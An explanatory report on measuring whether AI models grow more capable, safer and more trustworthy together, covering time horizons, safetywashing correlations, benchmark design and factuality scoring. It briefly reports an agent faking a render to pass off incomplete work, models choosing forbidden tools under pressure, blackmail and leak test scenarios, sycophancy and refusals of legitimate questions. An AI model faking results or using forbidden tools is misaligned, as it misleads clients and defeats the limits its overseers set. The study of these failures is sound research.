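# Judging whether AI systems are becoming more capable, safer and more trustworthy at the same time

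## What counts as more capable, safer and more trustworthy

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) usually present a new model as both more capable and safer than the last one. Critics often reply that developers sacrifice one for the other, either by rushing out capable systems with too little safety work or by adding restrictions until the product gets worse. Both sides cite test scores. Judging between them requires some agreement on what "capable" and "safe" mean, how to measure them, and which pattern of results would favour each side.

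Suppose a developer releases a new language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It solves more programming tasks than the old model, refuses more requests for dangerous help, and invents fewer facts. It is better in every way only if some further conditions hold. The higher programming score must carry over to work that people want done. The extra refusals must be of dangerous requests, because a model that refused everything would also get a perfect mark. The model must invent fewer facts because it knows more or admits ignorance at the right moments, not because it avoids questions the old model got right. And nothing left out of the announcement can have got worse. This last condition is the hardest to check, because almost all leading developers publish capability results, while results on safety, fairness and the like remain sparse, according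 to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Whether the scores belong to the same product also matters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do research in those fields. If a company with two such products quoted the restricted version's hacking score next to the public version's refusal rate, both figures would be accurate, but neither product would have both.

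### Three terms

Capability is what a system can do when someone uses it as well as possible, so a tester with poor tools or a small budget will understate it.

Safety is how well a system avoids causing harm by accident, through misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody intended. It depends partly on capability. A model too weak to write a working computer virus needs no safeguard against writing one, but a more skilled successor with the same training to refuse harmful requests may be more dangerous.

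Trustworthiness is how far people have good grounds to rely on a system. This differs from how far they actually rely on it, which a survey or a sales figure can capture. For example, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety gave several AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) a real architect's commission for a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. According to the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking render that it had faked with an image generator. The 3D model that the render should have been based on was misshapen and had no textures. A client who looked only at the render would have trusted the work without good grounds.

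Good grounds also depend on who checked. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and took no payment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary is stronger evidence than a developer's own claims, but weaker than a report the developer could not edit.

### How developers make and test a model

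In pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce errors. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, including knowledge it should not share. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. In one widespread method, learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those picks, then trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This method can teach a model both to be helpful and to refuse requests. But raters reward what looks good to them, so they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. As a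 result, the training can lead people to trust a model more without making it more trustworthy.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits the method with gains in coding and mathematics, but notes that it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

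A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. It makes models comparable, but it measures only what is in the set. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, because developers train towards them and because the scores no longer distinguish between the best models once those models solve nearly every task.

### Measuring capability

The best-known current measure avoids that ceiling by expressing capability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon is not how long the model runs, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people.

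METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of their successful times. It runs each model six times on each task. Then it fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h the model's 50% horizon, the curve gives the probability of success as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

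where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For an 80% chance the ratio (h/t)^b has to equal 4, so the 80% horizon is always shorter: if b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two.

A horizon averages very uneven results. GPT-5, from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

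Time horizons have grown quickly from about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

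Time horizons rank models well but are much less good at showing how much models have improved. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

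The tasks also differ from most jobs in that they come with full instructions and a program can usually mark the result. Models did worse on the work in METR's November update that calls for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, although newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks within a year. Models have also fallen short on work inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents speed up the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. When the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met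 its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The technology writer Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they rest on Naam's own conversion from one capability index to another, but it is hard to dispute that there is a large gap.

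*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 messy projects, most of them past work by freelancers, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a human 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

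At launch in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of the progress comes from better use of the models. For the Fable 5 round, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a full desktop with over 30 professional applications and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. This fits the definition of capability, but it means that a rise in the score is not due to the model alone.

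Scores for work of this kind can depend heavily on whether people or an automated judge did the marking, so readers should check which was used. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, where it agreed with human judges. On GPT-5.5, however, the automated judge gave a pass rate of 17.9%, while the human judges gave 6.25%. The automated judge still ranked the models almost correctly.

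The two measures also differ on what makes work hard for AI. Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. But on the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as human time rose. Models finish some long jobs in minutes and fail at quick ones such as transcribing music. The claim that recent models are becoming more capable is well supported on both measures, but "twice as capable" has no settled meaning.

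### Five markers, and what they leave out

Safety and trustworthiness have no headline measure of this sort. The practical course is to follow several markers, measurable properties whose improvement would count as progress:

- Factuality: how often a model's statements are true, and whether it admits what it does not know.
- Robustness: how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, noisy or deliberately misleading.
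- Security: how well it withstands people who try to hijack it, steal from it or turn it to harmful use.
- Privacy protection: how little it gives away about the people whose data it has learned from or handles.
- Interpretability: how well people can find out why it produced a given output.

Official and expert lists overlap heavily with these five. The voluntary framework for managing AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Factuality and robustness are not listed separately and fit best under "valid and reliable". Stanford HAI uses fourteen dimensions, ten of which cite the NIST framework, and adds topics such as environmental sustainability and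 people's ability to contest a decision. Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* sets out ten problems for AI2050, a research initiative that Manyika chairs with Eric Schmidt. The first is capability. The second covers all five markers, along with bias, toxic output and psychological harm. The third is control, which means keeping increasingly powerful systems aligned with what people intend.

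Some things the five markers omit, such as legal liability or human oversight, describe institutions more than models, and no test of a model could score them. Fairness is also omitted, but it can be tested. A bank, for example, can check whether a credit model makes more errors about one group of customers than another. The omission matters because fairness can decline as the markers improve. Stanford HAI cites research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness. A system could therefore improve on all five markers and treat some people worse than before. None of the five directly measures whether a model pursues goals its developers never intended. Interpretability comes closest, since it may let people look for such goals.

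### Capability and safety on two axes

Picture a chart with capability along the bottom and safety up the side. (One vertical axis squeezes many markers into one, which is acceptable for a sketch.) Every system is a point. The trade-off frontier is the line through the best attainable combinations, where more of one good requires giving up some of the other. Imagine that a developer can set a model's caution to strict, medium or lax, with these invented results:

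| Caution | Old model: tasks solved | Old model: dangerous requests refused | New model: tasks solved | New model: dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 95% | 60% | 96% |
| Medium | 60% | 85% | 72% | 88% |
| Lax | 65% | 70% | 80% | 72% |

Switching the old model from medium to strict gains ten points of safety and loses ten points of capability, which is a move along its frontier. The new model moves the frontier outward because it scores higher on both at every setting. Replacing the old model at medium with the new one at medium is a joint improvement, a change that makes at least one measured property better and none worse.

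But the developer might ship the new model tuned to lax. Although the frontier would still have moved outward, customers would have a product that refuses 72% of dangerous requests, down from 85% for the old one. The developer would have used the whole advance to raise capability and given up some safety as well. Capability and safety can also improve together without the frontier moving. If the old model had been badly tuned, solving 55% of tasks and refusing 80% of dangerous requests, tuning it properly to medium would have raised both figures without any new technique.

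A single change can improve both capability and safety, improve one at the expense of the other, or affect only one. A model that gets better at following instructions may follow both its user's requests and its safety rules more closely. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens can also block a vaccine researcher. Better locks on the servers that store a company's model improve security without changing any capability score.

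A series of releases cannot show how capability and safety are related. Each new model usually comes with more computing power, better data and more safety work, so both scores can rise even if, within each model, every gain in safety reduces capability. A developer can therefore be right that both have improved while a critic is right that there is still a trade-off between them. To find the relation, researchers have to hold the model fixed and change one thing. The capability lost when a developer makes a model safer is called the alignment tax, shown as a horizontal distance on the chart. Rising safety scores are also ambiguous when they have a high capability correlation, meaning that they closely follow general capability and may add little separate information.

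Joint improvement requires only a ranking on each axis, so Fithian's finding about unequal steps doesn't affect it. An alignment tax also requires a scale, so it is more vulnerable to that finding. The weakness of joint improvement is its strictness. If a model is truly better on capability and all five markers, and each test independently has a 90% chance of detecting this, the chance that all six tests do so is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. Nearly half the time, the model would appear not to have improved on at least one measure.

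## Choosing markers that measure more than capability

A safety score can rise because a developer made a model safer, or merely because the model got better at answering questions. TruthfulQA, for example, is a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. A model that has learned more facts will repeat fewer of them, even if no one tried to make it more honest. A developer who reports the higher score as a safety gain is counting the same improvement as progress in both capability and safety.

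In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how easily people can make this mistake. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress, which can happen without bad faith. A company may want to look responsible, or a researcher may describe ordinary work in terms that suit a safety funder. Sometimes readers classify a paper as safety research only because a safety team wrote it.

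### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues started by making two tables, one for 26 chat models, which had gone through post-training, and one for 27 base models, which had gone through pretraining only. Each table had one row for each model and one column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, such as exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and commonsense reasoning (HellaSwag).

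Scores on different tests are not directly comparable, since a five-point gap may be large on one test and trivial on another. Each column of scores was therefore rescaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one.

Next they needed a single number for each model. A plain average of the columns would have served, but they used the first principal component, the weighted sum that spreads the models out as much as possible (for weights of a fixed overall size). A benchmark whose results rise and fall with most of the others gets a large weight, and one that goes its own way gets a small one. If z_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and w_j is that benchmark's weight, then

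capability score of model i = w_1 z_i1 + w_2 z_i2 + … + w_12 z_i12

Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, for instance, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. The component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so one number captured most, but far from all, of the differences between models.

Finally, they ran the same models on each safety benchmark, reversed the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation with the capability score. This is the benchmark's capability correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, not the gaps between their scores.

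Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, with 5 the best, and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The two ranks differ by one for four of the models and by zero for the middle one, so the squared differences add up to 4. With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

With only five models, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in 15, because eight of the 120 possible safety rankings give a correlation that high.

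Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 0.8 becomes 80%. To decide what counts as a high correlation, they correlated the capability benchmarks with each other and got an average of 67.5%. A safety benchmark at that level correlates with general capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with each other. They treat anything below 40% as low.

### The 2024 results

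Around half of the safety benchmarks turned out to have high correlations. These are the main results for chat models:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of answers in conversation, marked by a language model | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Which of two anonymous models' answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
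| Avoiding misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Expert science questions, used in research on supervising strong models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Coping with deliberately tricky or altered text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 81.5%, 65.5%, 45.8% |
| Bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Bias when the facts are unclear | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three attack methods | −28.4% to −42.8% |
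| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The figures are out of date, since newer systems have long overtaken every model in the study, but the pattern is still useful. Tests of what a model knows, including a test of moral knowledge, mostly rank near the top, above tests of what a model does. More capable models were better at recognising the right thing to do but, in the sycophancy test, more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues warn against trusting this distinction without measuring, because plausible arguments about which benchmarks would track capability had predicted the results poorly.

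A strongly negative correlation with capability also needs careful reading. A model does well on WMDP by getting questions about dangerous subjects wrong. Ren and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is not prone to safetywashing, and training a bigger model indeed cannot improve the score. But a correlation of −87.5% is as strong as one of +87.5%, so until developers start removing or blocking dangerous knowledge, WMDP is more or less a capability test with the scoring reversed.

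Small choices in the design of a test can move it from one end of the table to the other. BBQ has questions about passages that describe people from different social groups. In the ambiguous questions, the passage does not settle the answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell. In the others, the passage contains the answer, so they test reading comprehension, and their capability correlation was 76.8%. BBQ includes these questions only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind was among the developers that reported scores on them as a safety result.

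The scoring rule can matter just as much. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One popular measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and what happened (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. If a model states confidence c and is right a share p of the time, its expected score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

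Only the first term of the Brier score concerns calibration. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that states 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better, lower score. On exam questions, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, compared with 20.1% for a measure built on the first term alone.

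### Newer models

The capability score still works as a summary. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Zhu reported that the first principal component of twelve benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026, explained 79.4% of the variance across 96 model configurations. But a single score leaves out some differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions a second component that separates out models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

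Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, came closest to repeating the safety half of the study. They ran 53 models, including GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable rankings. They compared the benchmarks with each other instead of building one capability score. Judged by the size of the correlation, whether positive or negative, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to benchmarks for other safety concepts. The difference in average correlation was only 0.04, or 0.06 among the 26 models released since October 2024. A difference that small probably reflects how little safety benchmarks have in common as well as how much they share with capability.

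The confusion over BBQ also persists. Model rankings on its accuracy score, which averages both kinds of question, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ was the only bias benchmark from the study that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025, and the only one that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

For agents, the relation between safety and capability is weaker and less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured capability by MMLU and GPQA on about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Capability had a correlation of +0.60 with success on simulated retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. In a larger panel of about 40 models, the last two correlations were −0.16 and +0.34. Neither change was large enough to rule out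 chance, so these results don't establish that capable agents are either safer or more dangerous. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) notes that several benchmark developers have found more capable models easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. It also reports that different agent-safety benchmarks rank the same models in contradictory orders, which makes any general claim about capability and agent safety fragile.

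### How much a correlation can prove

The method's obvious weakness is that capability and safety work tend to grow together from one release to the next, so a safety score could rise with capability even if safety training caused all of the improvement. On Zhu's leaderboard, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the general capability factor. The correlation also depends on which models are tested. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. A highly capable model therefore looked ignorant of dangerous subjects because its developer had trained it to decline. Someone could lower a favoured benchmark's correlation with capability by picking models with unusual safety training.

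Ren and colleagues can accept most of this, because they use the correlations mainly for forecasting. If a property has improved with scale so far, it will probably keep improving, so safety researchers would do better to work on the problems that persist. They also advise rechecking the correlations as training methods change. This use is reasonable, but the forecast depends on developers continuing whatever safety work they did before. If a company cut that work because the correlation was high, the correlation might disappear.

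A safety improvement can benefit users whatever its source. If a new chatbot gives fewer false answers about drug doses, patients are better off even if nobody at the company was thinking about safety. But announcements tend to conflate the claim that a new model is safer than the old one in some respect with the claim that the company's safety work made it so. A safety score's high correlation with capability does not refute the first claim, but a score that would have risen anyway is poor evidence for the second. Neither claim implies that total risk has fallen, since added knowledge also helps malicious users.

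Ren and colleagues go further and argue that "alignment" evaluations largely measure capability. Their evidence is MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which record the answers that people or an AI judge like best. This is a good reason not to treat popularity as a measure of safety, but it has little bearing on whether a model pursues goals that nobody intended. The blackmail scenarios used by Wang and colleagues come closer to that question, and more capable models did not tend to do better in them.

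A low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero. Among the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared, pairs described as testing the same thing, such as refusal or bias, often had correlations near zero or negative. The pairs may be testing different aspects of a broad concept, or some of the tests may be bad, and the correlations alone do not show which.

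A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, gives a model credit for every part of a task it doesn't complete, whether it refused or tried and failed. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on it, and Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score and the second-lowest score on GPQA.

### Comparing like with like

The best remedy is for a developer to train one base model with and without a new safety method and run the same tests on both versions. If the two versions are equally accurate, the Brier score is a reasonable measure of calibration, although it is misleading for comparing different models. Ren and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind between chat models and base models. Calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in the chat models, which suggests that post-training made them worse at judging their own certainty.

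Ren and colleagues doubt, however, that people will keep making such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. In earlier research on image recognition, some measures of robustness controlled for capability, but later papers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the test. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving an agent two tools that could each complete its task, one safe and one that it is clearly warned not to use. Choosing the safe tool takes no extra skill. That tool returns errors, however, and the agent comes under pressure from deadlines or a lack of resources. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% for choosing forbidden tools, and 59.3% when the researchers gave those tools harmless-sounding names but left the warnings unchanged. Capability cannot explain the increase, because the model was the same.

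Outsiders rarely have access to matched versions of a model, but they can use statistics to remove some of the confusion. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Across all 100 combinations, higher accuracy on exam questions went with fewer successful attacks, a correlation of −0.47. Once the researchers subtracted the averages for each model and each language, the correlation shrank to −0.03. Nearly all of the apparent link came from some models and some languages doing better overall.

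Another option is to report the part of a safety score that capability does not predict. In the example of the five models, the best-fitting straight line predicts a safety rank of 3 + 0.8 × (capability rank − 3):

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Predicted safety rank | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | +0.6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3.8 | +1.2 |
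| E | 5 | 4 | 4.6 | −0.6 |

Model E is the second safest of the five, but it is less safe than expected for its capability. Model A, the least capable, is somewhat safer than expected. Model D is the safest both in absolute terms and relative to its capability, so it is the obvious place to look for a safety method worth copying.

Differences in safety rankings that capability does not explain can be more than noise. After Wang and colleagues removed the part of each ranking that capability explained, AgentHarm still had a correlation of +0.72 with a separate jailbreak test across 19 models. The uncertainty was wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, and both tests concern harmful requests, so the result supports using AgentHarm to measure compliance with such requests, not safety in general. They also found large differences between developers whose models had similar capability. This fits the idea that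 safety depends partly on developers' choices, though the study could not show the cause.

The adjusted score discards any safety that capability really did bring. It is also relative to the other models in the comparison, so a dangerous model can score well if the others are worse. Developers should therefore publish it alongside the raw score.

### A checklist for markers

Independence from capability is not the only thing to look for in a marker. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Both reviews found weaknesses that readers can check for without running any tests.

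- Validity: does the test measure the property in its name, and little else? Only 53.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with evidence on this. Reading a few questions often helps, as it does with BBQ. So does a second test of the same property in another format. Desai and colleagues found that sharing an AI judge predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models better than sharing a subject did.

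- Resistance to gaming: could a model score well without having the property? In R-Judge, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.690, more than five of the 21 real models got. Tests of refusal invite the same trick, so they need a matching test of over-refusal. Some questions should also stay private, because published ones find their way into training data, and even private ones may fail if a model recognises that it is under test.

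- Room to improve: do the best models still differ? With one well-known jailbreak prompt, 11 of the 22 models that Wang and colleagues tested refused every request, which made them impossible to tell apart. Averaging over three prompts solved the problem. Desai and colleagues set aside a benchmark as saturated when the gap between the best model and the middle one was less than 5% of the scale.

- Known error: how large a difference could be luck? Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. If a model refuses 90% of 500 dangerous requests, sampling error alone is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so a rival's 92% proves nothing. Relations between benchmarks are shakier still. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models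 it was +0.02.

- Link to harm: would a better score mean that fewer people get hurt, or get hurt less badly? Yu and colleagues found that 79% of safety benchmarks rely mainly on pass or fail rates and that only 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of severity. They suggest multiplying the share of dangerous requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, the failure rates were 2.2% for self-harm and 15.2% for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But requests for sexual content were also far more common. Their formula gives about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and 9,000 for sexual content. (Their published table has 1,200 for the latter, which does not match its own inputs.) Even the corrected figures count failures and not injuries, and a single bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than a great many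 about sex.

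## Measuring factuality

Factuality is the first of the five markers, and a model can fall short on it in four ways. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a drug and gets a wrong number. If the model never learned the right number, it lacks knowledge. If the pharmacist pasted in the drug's leaflet and the model misreported it, the model was unfaithful to a supplied document. If the model was unsure and guessed, it failed to abstain. And if it gives the right number to a neutral question but a wrong one when instructed to play down risks, it is dishonest, because it contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

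People often use "hallucination", which usually means a plausible falsehood stated as fact, for several kinds of false answer that need different remedies. For example, a bigger model may know the correct dose of one drug, but it may still guess about the next drug or follow instructions to mislead.

### Knowledge and faithfulness

The FACTS suite, which Google released in December 2025, tests both knowledge and faithfulness. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four parts:

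- Parametric: 2,104 trivia questions that models must answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, but five openly available models all failed every question.
- Search: 1,884 questions, many of which take several look-ups. All models use the same search engine.
- Multimodal: about 1,500 questions about images.
- Grounding: requests for long answers that draw only on a supplied document.

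In the grounding test, a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model could avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing, so AI judges also fail answers that are too vague to help, such as a summary saying only that wind energy is clean but has challenges.

These are the percentages of accurate answers for seven of the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The overall score is the average of the four parts.

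| Model | Overall | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 40.1 | 51.5 | 64.6 |
| o4-mini | 37.6 | 29.3 | 34.5 | 20.5 | 66.2 |

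Newer models have replaced all of these, but the table still shows that the skills are only loosely related. OpenAI's o3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on knowledge but about half as high on faithfulness to documents. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the knowledge score rose by 13 points and the faithfulness score fell by five. Google DeepMind's announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), highlighted that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors in search and 35% fewer from memory, but showed the fall in faithfulness only in its table of results.

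That fall is larger than sampling error, but the AI judges also make errors. On 320 answers that people had also rated, the two judges agreed with the human ratings 76% and 72% of the time. People had approved about 79% of the answers, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them more often. Cheng and colleagues chose these two judges because they did best on a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported answers. A five-point difference could partly reflect a change in writing style that leads the judges to reject more answers, but the 40-point gap between o4-mini and GPT-5 is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

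SimpleQA Verified is a narrower test of knowledge, with 1,000 short questions on subjects such as politics, science and sport. Google built it by cleaning up an earlier OpenAI benchmark. Google DeepMind reported scores of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

A model can score low on such a test because it doesn't know the answers or because it declines to guess. In Epoch AI's own runs of the benchmark, documented in *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026 Epoch therefore started telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The scores now measure knowledge more cleanly, but they no longer measure abstention.

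### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring tests rewards models for making things up. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen a person's birthday only once has little basis for telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that the share of such facts a model gets wrong just after pretraining should be at least about the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

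Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so the best strategy is to answer everything. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score an honest "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

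Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to set the penalty to match. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5 a mistake costs one point, with 0.75 it costs three, and with 0.9 it costs nine. (The paper's text gives a penalty of two for 0.75, which doesn't match its own formula.)

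Suppose model A answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B gets 62 right and 8 wrong, and abstains on the other 30.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 70 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | −10 |

Plain accuracy favours A, and every other row favours B. The two score equally when t is about 0.27. This is what we would expect if B is simply A with the habit of abstaining, because A correctly answered 8 of the 30 questions B declined, or 27%. Declining those questions is sensible for almost everyone except someone who is happy with any answer that has a one-in-four chance of being right. At a threshold of 0.9, both models score lower than one that never answers. If the instructions stated the threshold, a model could do better by declining more questions, which is why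 Kalai and colleagues want it included.

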